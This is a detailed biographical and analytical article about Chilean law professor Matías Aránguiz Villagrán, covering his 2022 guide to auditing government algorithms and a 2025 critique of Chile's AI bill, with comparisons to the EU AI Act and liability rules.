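# Matías Aránguiz Villagrán: career and work on technology law, AI regulation and China

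## Education, academic posts and field of work

Matías Aránguiz Villagrán is a lawyer and law professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (UC), in Santiago. His field is technology law, particularly AI regulation, which concerns the duties the law should place on people who build AI systems, companies that sell them and public offices that use them to make decisions about citizens. He wrote *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (2022), a guide to auditing government algorithms published by the Inter-American Development Bank (the 2022 guide). With Carlos Amunátegui of the same law faculty and Alejandro Jara of UC's mathematics faculty, he wrote *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a critique of the AI bill before Chile's Congress (the 2025 report). He has a law degree from Santiago and a background in finance and AI regulation from two universities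 in Shanghai.

### Studies in Santiago and Shanghai

The most detailed record of his training is *China* (2020), a course brochure from the Centro de Estudios Internacionales UC. It describes him as an *abogado UC*, which in Chile means a lawyer who studied at UC. By then he held a master's degree in finance from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics and was a doctoral candidate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with a project on the regulation of AI in financial markets. The brochure doesn't date any of these studies, and neither the 2022 guide nor the 2025 report shows whether he finished the doctorate.

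Financial markets had supervisors, licences and reporting duties long before anyone used machine learning in them. A researcher who asks how to regulate AI there starts from an authority that already has powers, and has to work out what it lacks when a model, instead of a bank employee, approves a loan or places an order. This is a narrower question than how to regulate AI in general. In the 2025 report, published five years after the brochure, Aránguiz and two co-authors objected to a general AI statute that neglects the criteria of each sector. That objection fits well with the thesis topic, but it is a guess that it grew out of the thesis, because the brochure doesn't give the thesis's argument and the report was joint work.

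### Practice, teaching and posts at UC

According to Centro de Estudios Internacionales UC, in late 2020 Aránguiz was a partner at the firm Quarkz Legal, deputy director of UC's Law, Science and Technology Program, and coordinator of its *diplomado* in personal data protection. A *diplomado* is a certificate course, mostly for people who already have a profession, and does not lead to an academic degree.

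Chile was debating a new data protection law at the time. A reform in June 2018 had made the protection of personal data a constitutional guarantee, but the statute needed to put it into practice was still under discussion. Facultad de Derecho UC's *Revista Derecho UC 2019* (2019) records a colloquium on that statute, moderated by Danielle Zaror, who taught in the same *diplomado*. The speakers wanted Chile to adopt the best international practice, but they also held that copying a foreign law is useless if nobody can apply it under Chilean conditions. Aránguiz is not listed among the speakers, but he and his co-authors later raised the same concern about AI, since the Chilean AI bill takes much of its design from the European Union. Congress passed the data protection law in 2024, and it also creates a supervisory agency.

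The brochure is for a course he helped to teach, "China: Business, Technology, Law and International Relations", which ran online from 17 November to 17 December 2020 with 24 hours of live classes. The course was open to anyone with a first degree and required no prior knowledge of relations between Chile and China. Its topics included China's technological rise and what it offers Latin America, Chinese companies in Chile, and the practical law of doing business between the two regions. The other teachers included Pablo Cabrera, Chile's ambassador in Beijing from 2004 to 2006, Chen Tao Tao of Tsinghua University, and Vivian Zhuang, who represented the Chilean bank BCI in Shanghai. The brochure does not list who taught each session, so it is unclear what he taught. UC offered the course again in November and December 2024, according to Facultad de Derecho UC's *Memoria Derecho 2024* (2024),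 but the entry names no teachers.

The title page of the 2022 guide, dated March, lists him as professor and deputy director of the Program. The December 2025 report places him at UC's law faculty without giving a rank or position, so it is unclear whether he was still deputy director. None of these documents mentions an academic post outside Chile. The only connections with China they record are his study in Shanghai and his teaching in Santiago.

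### The Law, Science and Technology Program

UC's law faculty formally established the Program in October 2015. The faculty describes its purpose as interdisciplinary research where law meets the exact sciences and technology. The reasoning is that legislators and judges increasingly have to settle questions that require technical knowledge, and lawyers who lack it will write poor statutes and judgments. The Program therefore aims to train lawyers and legal researchers who know scientific problems well and can work with scientists on laws, expert reports and court decisions. It also runs continuing education and public events for lawyers.

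Raúl Madrid directed the Program in 2019, and Facultad de Derecho UC's *Memoria Derecho 2021* (2021) still lists him as director. Aránguiz was deputy director by November 2020, so he very probably served under Madrid.

The Program's events in 2019 included seminars on blockchain and on the right to be forgotten. Blockchain is a way of keeping a shared ledger on many computers so that no single institution has to vouch for it. Madrid, Carolina Veas of the law firm Carey and José Alberto Bravo, founder of a company that incubates blockchain projects, discussed how such ledgers work and what happens to trust and power when a register no longer needs a central keeper. Madrid also announced a new line of research on the legal effects. The right to be forgotten is a person's claim that others should stop circulating old information about them. Arthur Ferreira Neto, from a Catholic university in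 southern Brazil, compared cases from several legal systems and identified the criteria on which courts tend to accept the claim. Ángela Vivanco of UC examined its basis in Chilean law and the limits that the Supreme Court had set. The Facultad de Derecho UC does not mention Aránguiz in connection with either seminar, so the seminars are evidence about the Program, which he either already belonged to or later joined, and only indirectly about him.

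In 2024 the Program helped the faculty's centre for risk and insurance design a card game for teaching civil law, insurance law and legal history. The centre belongs jointly to the law and mathematics faculties, and Professor Alejandro Jara contributed to its work on longevity insurance the same year. Lawyers and mathematicians at UC were thus already working together before Aránguiz, Amunátegui and Jara co-wrote the 2025 report.

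### Publications on AI

Aránguiz is the sole author of the 2022 guide, which is for policymakers in Latin America and the Caribbean and people who lead public projects that use automated decision support systems. These systems are software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Sebastián Dueñas did research for the guide, Maximiliano Maneiro of Uruguay's agency for electronic government reviewed it, and the consultancy Eticas took part in early discussions. The guide includes the usual notice that its opinions are not necessarily those of the bank.

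UC's public policy centre, the Centro de Políticas Públicas, convened a group of academics to contribute to the parliamentary debate on the AI bill, and published the resulting 2025 report as number 44 in its series on pending legislation. The report presents the joint views of its three authors and doesn't attribute any particular argument to Aránguiz. The 2022 guide is the safer source for his own opinions, though it addresses a narrower question and is more than three years older.

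### Framework law or sectoral rules, before release or after harm

One of the two legal choices behind this work is whether to regulate a technology through a framework law or sector by sector. A framework law is a single general statute that covers a technology in every field of use, while sectoral regulation gives each field, such as health or banking, separate rules and its own regulator. Chile has recent statutes of both kinds, and Amunátegui and colleagues list them among the laws that an AI statute would join. The Cybersecurity Framework Law of 2024 covers many industries, and the Fintec Law of 2023 covers technology-based financial services, which the financial market regulator supervises.

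If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, under a framework law for AI it follows the general statute's duties for credit decisions as well as banking law. Under sectoral regulation, the financial supervisor sets the requirements for lending models, while a health authority writes quite different rules for software that reads X-rays. A framework law provides a common vocabulary and covers fields whose regulators have been slow to act, but its single set of rules has to fit very different systems and may repeat or contradict what the sector already requires. Sectoral regulators know their own field, but some fields have no strong regulator, and a system that serves several fields may face several sets of demands.

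The other choice, which is independent of the first, is when the law intervenes. It can require checks before a product reaches the market, or it can let developers release products freely and make them pay for any harm that follows. Medicines need approval before sale, under rules specific to that sector. Chile's Civil Code contains a general duty to compensate for damage, which covers almost every activity but applies only after the damage occurs.

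The EU's AI Act of 2024, the main model for the Chilean bill, combines a framework law with control before release. It works through risk categories, legal classes of AI use that each carry their own duties. There are four levels in the usual presentation of the Act:

| Risk level | Example | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | An authority scores people on their social behaviour and then penalises low scorers in unrelated matters | Prohibition |
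| High | An employer uses software to filter job applications | Permission, subject to strict requirements and a check before the product reaches the market |
| Limited | A company puts a chatbot on its customer service page | A duty to make clear that the customer is dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | An email service filters out spam | Almost no duties under the Act |

Most of the requirements apply at the high-risk level. The provider of the recruitment software has to identify and reduce its risks, examine its training data, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The product then undergoes a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets all these requirements. For most high-risk uses the provider does this check itself, without an outside examiner, so "control before release" is less strict here than the licensing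 of a medicine.

These duties do not apply yet. Amunátegui and colleagues reported in December 2025 that a delay was under consideration. An amendment has since moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The four levels classify uses, so the same software can change level when its purpose changes. A program that summarises documents carries minimal risk in a book club but high risk if an employer uses it to rank candidates. General-purpose models are hard to classify this way because they can write, translate, advise and program, and their developers cannot know every purpose customers will find. The first draft of the Act, from 2021, did not account for generative AI, so the final text has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those that pose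 a "systemic risk". One of the main criteria for systemic risk is the amount of computation used in training, with the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), although this does not directly show how the model will be used.

Relying on liability after harm spares legislators from predicting how a technology will be used, but it creates a problem of proof. Under fault-based liability, the injured person must show that someone failed to take due care. A rejected job applicant would have to find out that software made the selection, obtain evidence about how it worked, and persuade a court that a careful developer would have built it differently. The developer or the employer holds nearly all of that evidence. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but it makes careful developers pay too. Under either rule, compensation arrives late, and for a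 family that has wrongly lost a social benefit, the delay can matter more than the amount. Small losses spread over thousands of people may never reach a court.

The algorithmic audit, the subject of the 2022 guide, falls between these two moments. Aránguiz Villagrán recommends auditing at the end of a pilot, when the system has already handled real cases in, say, one small city, and the government can still decide not to extend it to the rest of the country.

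## The 2022 guide to auditing government algorithms

Aránguiz Villagrán wrote the 2022 guide for Latin American and Caribbean officials who are accountable for the results of automated decision support systems. His formal definition of such a system, taken from the OECD, is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Among the risks he lists is that public bodies without the staff to build their own software often buy a general-purpose tool and adapt it.

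Aránguiz defines an algorithmic audit as a study of a system and its development, including its design and training data, and of its effects on accuracy, fairness, discrimination, privacy and security. He writes that audits basically establish whether a system complies with some standard, and that they are not enough to mitigate its impact. He is most concerned with errors of inclusion, which give benefits to people who don't need them, and errors of exclusion, which deny benefits to people who do.

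### Criticality

How much care a system needs depends on its criticality, which combines importance and risk. A system is important if it directly assigns rights or subsidies, works in a sensitive field such as health or prisons, or supplies other systems with information. For risk, Aránguiz Villagrán looks at three properties of the harm:

- Probability: how often the system is wrong.
- Depth: how badly an error hurts the person concerned. Errors that cost someone life, freedom, property or essential aid are the most serious.
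- Distribution: whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups. His example is facial recognition that makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people.

The guide has no thresholds and no formula for combining these factors, so two officials could rank the same system differently. But it makes a system hard to defend on average accuracy alone. Under the guide, more critical systems need more documentation and stronger precautions, such as having a person decide cases from a particular subgroup, and some systems are so risky that the government should not introduce them.

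The guide also describes the EU's four risk levels, but does not criticise them or relate them to criticality. The EU assigns risk levels by type of use, whereas criticality depends partly on measured errors, so two benefits systems with the same purpose can differ in criticality.

### Contracts, auditors and stages

Aránguiz Villagrán advises agencies to prepare for audits before they buy a system, by writing a right to unlimited audits into the contract and requiring access to the source code and technical documentation. The Chilean state's standard terms for buying AI projects have included a similar provision since 2022. It lets the buyer request an independent algorithmic audit where a system may disadvantage legally protected groups, according to *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), a report by the country's transparency council, Consejo para la Transparencia. The audit is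 optional, and there is no evidence that the guide inspired the provision.

The auditor can be an outsider (a third-party audit), a supplier, client or contractor (a second-party audit), or a member of the institution's own staff (an internal audit). The auditor must not have helped to develop the system. Third-party auditors are the most independent but have the least access, because they judge the system by its results alone, while second-party auditors also get access to the server.

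After the audit at the end of the pilot, the guide recommends further ones at intervals, because data and social conditions change. The six stages of an audit come from a 2020 framework by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues:

| Stage | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Scope | Review the product requirements and design principles, study similar cases, assess the social impact |
| Stakeholder mapping | Interview the team and organise the answers |
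| Documentation | Prepare checklists and profiles of the data and the model |
| Testing | Review the documents, simulate faults, look for vulnerabilities, draw up a risk matrix |
| Analysis of results | Complete the risk matrix, plan the mitigation, write the report |
| Post-audit | Decide whether to keep the system or modify it, and follow up |

That framework is, according to its title, for *internal* auditing, and an outsider would find some of these tasks hard without the institution's cooperation. The guide lists interviews with the team but none with the people whose benefits are at stake, although it recommends a channel for their complaints.

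Aránguiz Villagrán recommends that auditors classify findings as compliant or non-compliant wherever possible. The results may stay inside the agency, or go to its superiors, to other public bodies, to universities and think tanks under non-disclosure agreements, or to the public. He starts from the principle that state documents are public, and he insists that evidence of discrimination should never be confidential, because people need it to defend themselves. But he doesn't say who decides how widely to share the results, which in practice probably leaves the choice to the agency under audit.

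### The COMPAS case

The guide's use case is headed "predictive surveillance" but is about the courts. COMPAS, a tool from the US company Northpointe, uses 137 questions to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to Aránguiz Villagrán, police arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 for driving a car whose passengers had taken part in a shooting. COMPAS rated him highly dangerous, and the court sentenced him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. The people concerned could not learn how the tool calculated the score because Northpointe kept the method a trade secret. Azuaje Pirela and Ordelin Font (2026) include the Loomis case among five court disputes involving algorithmic transparency and intellectual property.

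The point about secrecy holds, but several details in the guide are doubtful. The guide states that COMPAS considered ethnic origin, that courts used the tool to determine guilt, and that a press report led to its abandonment. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation, which the guide cites, race was not one of the questions. The worry was that answers about family or neighbourhood can stand in for race. The court considered Loomis's score when sentencing him, not when determining his guilt. After the investigation appeared, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld that sentence and allowed judges to keep using the scores, with warnings.

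The guide also gives an accuracy of about 71% across 16,000 cases, a figure from a New York study of people on probation that did not examine racial differences. ProPublica looked at those differences in Florida and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. ProPublica's result is more important by the guide's own criterion of distribution.

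### A worked example

Suppose a government pilots a benefits system in one small city, where 10,000 families apply. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Families with payroll records | Families with informal income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Eligible | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Eligible but rejected | 160 (4%) | 240 (16%) |
| Ineligible | 4,000 | 500 |
| Ineligible but accepted | 200 (5%) | 25 (5%) |

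The system is important because it directly assigns a subsidy. The probability of error looks modest, at 6.25% (625 wrong decisions). The depth is considerable if a rejected family needs the money for food or rent. The distribution is the worst part, because an eligible family with informal income is four times as likely to lose the benefit. Criticality is therefore high, despite an accuracy of almost 94%.

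At the scoping stage, the auditors decide that the system may wrongly reject no more than 8% of the eligible families in either group. In interviews, the developers explain that they trained the model mainly on payroll data, and the data profile confirms that it contains few informal workers. For the testing stage, caseworkers decide the applications again by hand, because there is no other way to know which rejections were wrong. The system fails the test with a wrongful rejection rate of 16%.

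Under the mitigation plan, caseworkers review all 715 rejections in the informal group, 240 of which are wrong. If they catch three quarters of the wrong ones, 60 remain, which is 4% of the group's eligible families and the same rate as in the other group. The government can then consider a wider launch. If it had skipped the audit and launched the system for a population a hundred times larger, with the same proportions, it would have wrongly rejected 24,000 eligible families with informal income.

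### Black boxes, verdicts and late audits

When a model is a "black box", such as a neural network whose rejections nobody can explain, Aránguiz Villagrán says technical audits can only assess whether the developers took the necessary precautions. This understates what audits can do, because the auditors in the example could find the 4% and the 16% by comparing the system's decisions with those of caseworkers, without understanding the model. But they couldn't tell a family why it was rejected, which the family may need to know for an appeal. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana (2025) describe the same limit in *Transparencia algorítmica y sistema de decisiones automatizadas en salud*. They note that people may be able to trace how a deep-learning system learned and still not know what led it to a particular result.

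Access to source code helps with some systems more than others. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the foundation Civio the code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Readers can check code that applies eligibility rules for mistakes in those rules. A neural network's code reveals much less, because the network's output depends mostly on numbers learned from data.

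Aránguiz Villagrán argues that binary verdicts are preferable because graded results create grey areas that undermine clarity and confidence in the audit. But error rates are matters of degree. In the example, the 8% limit equals 120 families with informal income, so a system that wrongly rejects 119 passes and one that wrongly rejects 121 fails, although they are practically the same. The choice of test matters even more, because an agency that chooses it after seeing the data can determine the verdict. The original system would pass both a test that required 90% accuracy and one that required equal rates of wrongful acceptance.

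Yes-or-no answers work for questions such as whether the contract permits an audit. For error rates, auditors could set the limit in advance and publish the measured rates beside the verdict. The guide partly allows for this, since it includes a risk matrix and sorts the answers by urgency after the audit.

Timing is a harder problem to fix because, as Aránguiz Villagrán acknowledges, an audit after the fact can improve future decisions but cannot undo early damage. Even an audit at the time he prefers would come too late for the 400 eligible families whom the pilot wrongly rejected, unless the government reopens their cases and pays what it owes. He suggests simulations before the pilot, and in the 2025 report he and his co-authors propose audits before the state uses a system. Wrongful rejections could also happen on a larger scale. *Transparencia Algorítmica* (2025), by the Mexican digital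 rights group R3D, cites a news report that Brazil's AI-powered social security app had rejected thousands of people by mistake.

In *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*, Hermosilla (2026) presents three newer tools for the earlier stages. They come from GobLab, the public innovation laboratory she directs at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, and consist of an assessment of a system's likely impact, a measurement of bias, and a transparency sheet with 44 questions. With suitable test data, a team could use the bias measurement to find the gap between 4% and 16% before any family applied. But the team that built the system can fill in all three, so they don't replace an independent auditor.

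### Disclosure and audits in the Chilean state

Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana point out that the Chilean state has no register of its algorithms and that no statute requires public bodies to publish them. The usual counts come from GobLab, and nobody knows how many systems they miss. *Informe nacional de Chile*, by Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, and Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025) both give GobLab's latest figure as 117 systems. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana give 127 for the March 2025 report, possibly by mistake. In November 2026, Sciaraffia wrote in *IA en el Estado* of more than 100. For 2021, Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina give 92 in one place and 50 in another, so the number of known systems has since either grown by about a quarter or more than doubled.

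The best evidence on disclosure is the transparency council's September 2025 review. Its staff posed as ordinary citizens and sent information requests to 18 central government bodies that seemed to use automated systems for benefits or services. Ten bodies reported 14 systems, one of them no longer in use. The agricultural development institute did not know whether it had any. The science ministry had no documents on its own system and explained that the ministerial team that developed it had left office in March 2022. An auditor following the guide could not get past the documentation stage at that ministry.

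The Consejo para la Transparencia also asked for reports on results, progress or audits. Four bodies had such reports for at least one system, but some were performance metrics or implementation reports rather than audits. The only document the council describes as an audit dates from 2018 and concerns the Social Household Registry, which the state uses to rate families' socioeconomic position. Public bodies use that rating in 21 benefits and procedures, including scholarships and school meals, so the registry is highly critical by the guide's test, and one audit in 2018 does not amount to periodic auditing. The public health insurer, Fonasa, uses neural networks in its review of medical leave. It had no evaluation reports and withheld part of the technical documentation, saying that disclosure could hinder its supervisory work.

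Since 2024, the council has issued voluntary recommendations on publication. It found ten public bodies with a section for algorithms on their transparency websites. Three described their systems there, largely as recommended, and seven declared none. Six other bodies had no such section, although they had reported current systems in reply to the requests. According to Hermosilla, requests about seven systems in 2019 produced only one complete answer, but the samples differ too much to establish a trend.

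Pilots can also end without a visible evaluation. In February 2019 the health ministry announced an algorithm to prioritise waiting lists for treatments outside the state's guaranteed programme. It named four regional health services for the launch and promised to make the information available nationwide within months. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana found that this did not happen. In 2023 the ministry told them, in reply to an information request, that the work was exploratory and not binding on hospitals. They found little information on how the ministry had used or evaluated the algorithm. The guide recommends an audit at this stage.

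Chile has no control mechanism specific to AI in public administration, according to Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, so ordinary administrative and judicial controls apply. The 2024 data protection law, due to take effect in December 2026, gives people the right to an explanation and human review of automated decisions. But Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana note that the article containing these rights does not apply to public bodies.

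## The 2025 critique of Chile's AI bill

The AI bill would give Chile its first general controls on AI, for both companies and public bodies. In the 2025 report, Amunátegui and colleagues support the bill's aim of protecting people from harmful uses but reject most of its design. They object to a single framework law and to fixing risk categories in advance, and would rely instead on sectoral rules, technical standards and the courts. The three authors take these positions jointly. They cite comments on the bill that Amunátegui made alone in 2024, but the only work by Aránguiz Villagrán they cite is the 2022 guide, so the auditing proposals are the easiest to connect with him personally.

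### From the 2023 motion to the Senate

The bill began as two proposals. In April 2023 members of the Chamber of Deputies introduced a motion that would have created a national AI commission, set authorisation procedures and classified AI systems by risk, according to the OECD's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026). President Gabriel Boric's government submitted its own bill on 7 May 2024. The *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024) defined AI broadly, as machine-based systems that infer predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from the information they receive.

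The Chamber merged the two and cut the government's text from 32 permanent articles to 18. The government filed amendments five times. The Chamber then approved the bill and sent it to the Senate, according to CADE Project's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara criticised this version in December 2025.

Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, wants a different law. In August 2026 his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruous" and announced a complete replacement, as T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported. The Senate's science committee waited for the new text, but it did not arrive. In early November the committee unanimously approved the idea of legislating on the existing bill, which was then ready for the full Senate, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado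 proyecto de ley* (2026). The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, and the government filed its replacement that day.

Article 6 of the bill, as the 2025 report quotes it, has four categories:

| Category | Uses |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Uses incompatible with fundamental rights. Nobody may distribute, market or put into service a system intended for them |
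| High risk | Autonomous systems, or safety components of products, that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, especially if they fail or someone uses them improperly |
| Limited risk | Uses with a non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error when people interact with the system |
| No evident risk | All other uses |

The prohibited uses include social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric recognition in public spaces. CNN Chile lists education, employment, health and public order as areas with stricter duties. A supervisor could audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, an inflation-linked unit that Chile uses for taxes and fines. In December 2026, 20,000 UTM was about US$1.4 million.

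### One law for a general-purpose technology

Amunátegui and colleagues first object to what the bill regulates. Banking law and insurance law each cover an activity, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology whose risks depend on where people use it. They therefore compare a framework law for AI to a "framework law of electricity" or a "framework law of mathematics". They give the example of a chatbot, which raises questions of consumer law in customer service and of medical liability in surgery.

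They expect a general statute to contradict existing rules and make it unclear which regulator is in charge. Chilean regulators have also started work without an AI law. The consumer agency has issued a circular on AI, and the financial market regulator has consulted on rules for investment advice and algorithmic trading.

The electricity comparison is weaker than it looks, because Chile has a general electricity statute, the Ley General de Servicios Eléctricos. It governs how companies generate and supply power, while other rules govern the medical devices that run on it. The authors propose a similar division for AI, with minimum standards for building any model, whatever its purpose, and sectoral rules for its use. They also suggest putting the building standards in a statute, so Chile would still need a general AI law, though a shorter one, and the disagreement is mostly about what that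 law should contain.

The authors would prioritize sectoral rules for consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices. They do not list employment or education, which have stricter duties under the bill. For bias and discrimination in general, they rely on the data protection law and the anti-discrimination law. They argue that a model needs a legal compliance audit of its training data rather than a separate layer of ethical principles, which would duplicate existing law.

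This works when a developer has used sensitive data without a legal basis, but less well for the benefits system in the example above. Its developers could have obtained every payroll record lawfully and still had too few informal workers in the data.

### Risk categories and compensation

The second argument is that nobody can classify the risks of AI in advance. Amunátegui and colleagues conclude that classifying AI by function no longer works for general-purpose models.

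But article 6 classifies uses, and the paper's chatbot example shows how that can work. A hospital that brings a chatbot into surgery knows how it will use it, and the bill covers organisations that deploy systems as well as those that supply them. The original developer may not know that the hospital exists. That is a real problem and a reason to divide duties carefully between developer and hospital, but the hospital's use can still be classified.

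The authors also doubt that the supervisor could enforce the categories. They expect some companies to hide their use of AI because they can't afford to comply, and note that the data protection agency would receive broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. Several of the objections they cite come from Amazon and ALAI, an association of internet companies, which have an interest in lighter obligations. However, the transparency council and the national AI centre, CENIA, raised similar problems.

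According to the critique, the science ministry replied that the bill requires no prior authorisation and that high-risk systems have to meet their obligations after release (*ex post*). The first claim seems right, since article 6 imposes no licence. The second is harder to reconcile with the article, which defines "use" to include development, testing and validation. A company that could be fined for a non-compliant product also has to prepare before selling it, whenever the inspection takes place. The bill is therefore probably more burdensome than the ministry's reply implies.

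The last objection is that the bill "does not protect the Chilean consumer", because it provides for fines but gives an injured person no way to get compensation. However, the Civil Code's general duty to compensate for damage would still apply, so a victim could sue even if the AI law didn't mention compensation.

The bill's supporters argue that classification by use lets the law leave harmless systems alone. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), for example, distinguishes an algorithm that aims to influence emotions from one that recommends music. The original proposal also included sandboxes, where companies can test systems under supervision, and help for smaller firms. The slides *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025) present the bill as combining EU rules, UNESCO and OECD principles, and the work of committees in both chambers.

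The better argument for the bill is that it also protects people who would never sue. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara acknowledge that digital harm can consist of small losses to many people, who generally have no standing to sue. They mention collective consumer actions as a parallel but don't propose one for AI. They would delete the bill's categories, offences and penalties, and they offer no other list of prohibited uses. The AI law would then no longer prohibit a city from scoring its residents' behaviour, though some other law might.

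### The European evidence

Much of the case against risk categories depends on the EU. Amunátegui and colleagues wrote that a long delay would make the EU's law practically useless and reveal weaknesses in its design. In July 2026, the EU did delay most high-risk duties by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year.

This supports the authors' view that the duties are hard to put into practice. It is weaker evidence against the categories themselves, because the EU changed the dates but kept the classification. It also means nobody has yet seen the EU's high-risk duties in operation. The authors' claim that such categories "have proved inefficient" goes further than the European experience supports.

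Two of their factual claims are wrong or doubtful. They state that no model in 2024 reached 10²⁵ training operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The usual approximation is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives:

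6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model was at nearly four times the threshold. The mistake only slightly weakens the argument that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated.

The authors also call the EU's Act the only comprehensive AI regulation. South Korea's legislature had passed a general AI law in December 2024, although it took effect only in January 2026. Peru, Chile's neighbour, passed a short AI law in 2023 and issued risk-based regulations under it in September 2025. The EU's Act was the most demanding of these, but Chile had more models to study than the authors' claim suggests.

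### Standards, audits and fault

Amunátegui and colleagues propose amending sectoral laws where AI exposes a gap and letting each regulator supervise AI with its existing powers. The general standards for building models would include duties to provide information, keep the system traceable and test it in proportion to the foreseeable harm. The level of care would depend on a person's role, from developer to professional user to end user. An identifiable person would always be accountable for the system's use.

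The state would have extra duties because the authors think it is harder to hold liable than a private company. A public body would have to examine and register a system before using it to allocate benefits, and an audit report would have to show that the system met minimum standards. Interested people could request the report under transparency rules. People affected by a decision would have a right to reasons they could understand, but not to a full account of how the model works.

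The authors cite the 2022 guide for the content of these audits, although the guide's preferred time for an audit is the end of a pilot. An audit before any use has to rely on old files or simulated cases, so a government might audit both before use and at the end of a pilot.

For private harm, the authors would keep fault-based liability and reject a special regime for AI. They propose a safe harbour under which the law would presume that a developer took due care if it has certified compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. They expect this to encourage good engineering, because compliance would reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits.

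The authors suggest that sectoral rules could, in exceptional cases, presume fault if the harm was highly foreseeable and the defendant had significant control over the risk and breached a recognised standard. A court might also reverse the burden of proof, but only if the operator had failed to keep the system traceable or had destroyed technical evidence.

### A surgical tool under both schemes

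Suppose a private clinic uses software that highlights blood vessels on a surgeon's screen. A patient has scar tissue from an earlier operation, and the software marks an artery as safe to cut. The surgeon cuts it, and the patient needs another operation.

Under the bill, the software is probably high risk, because it affects safety in a field with stricter duties. The bill also counts a serious injury as an "incident". The supervisor could audit the software and fine a company that had broken its duties. The patient would receive none of the fine and would have to sue the clinic or the developer under ordinary civil law. But if the supervisor had found a breach, the patient could use that finding as evidence.

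Under the 2025 proposal, the developer would have to follow the general building standards and the health sector's rules for medical devices. There would be no AI supervisor to investigate afterwards. The patient would sue and try to prove fault, damage and a causal link between them. If the developer produced its certificate, the court would presume it had taken due care.

The patient could try to rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the training images included almost nobody with scar tissue and that the developer had never tested such cases. The patient would need an expert and access to the developer's files. If the developer had kept no usable records, the burden of proof could shift to the developer. The surgeon might also be liable, for example if they had ignored a warning that the image was unreliable.

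Under a fault rule, the patient would get nothing if everyone had been careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, by contrast, covers software and requires an injured person to prove a defect, damage and causation, but not carelessness. Amunátegui and colleagues are right that the EU has no liability law specifically for AI, but they leave out this directive, which is the most relevant comparison for their scheme.

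In this example the proposal is not obviously better for the patient than the bill. The patient has to sue under either one, but under the proposal must do so without a supervisor's findings and against a developer with a presumption in its favour. The patient's position improves only if the health sector's rules presume fault, which the proposal allows but does not require.

### Problems with the safe harbour

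The certificate may provide little information about the product that caused the injury. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, so an auditor checks how the company organises its AI work and does not test whether a particular model recognises arteries. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify compliance with it. Amunátegui and colleagues call both technical standards for building models, which gives them too much credit. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if it also required testing the product for its intended use.

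It is also unclear who has to prove what. The authors endorse a rule of "proven fault", under which the victim normally proves carelessness, but they say it means "that diligence must be proved", which sounds like a task for the defendant. The safe harbour's presumption of care adds fairly little if the victim already has to prove fault, but the certificate could decide the case if the developer has to prove care.

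The most confusing passage comes at the end of the proposal. The authors have already rejected broad *responsabilidad objetiva* (strict liability) because it would discourage companies from entering the market, but they then write that courts would develop the scheme by setting "criteria of *responsabilidad objetiva*". Read literally, this brings back strict liability through the courts, although Chilean courts generally apply it only where a statute provides for it. It would also make the safe harbour pointless, since taking care is no defence to strict liability.

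They may have meant objective criteria for deciding when someone is at fault. This fits the rest of the text, and the summary of proposals repeats the fault rule without mentioning strict liability set by courts. They may instead reject only broad strict liability and accept it in a few cases, but they never say which cases, so a legislator would need clarification before turning the proposal into a statute.

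### The 2026 replacement and the data protection law

The government's replacement text has much in common with the 2025 report. Lincolao said in October that it would be more flexible and have no risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). Early drafts met technical, legal and fiscal objections inside the government, including from the finance ministry. One disputed proposal was to let technology firms write off 100% of their investments through accelerated depreciation, as Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported.

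The text that reached Congress on 4 December lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state, and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws, according to *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026). Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works are left for later debate.

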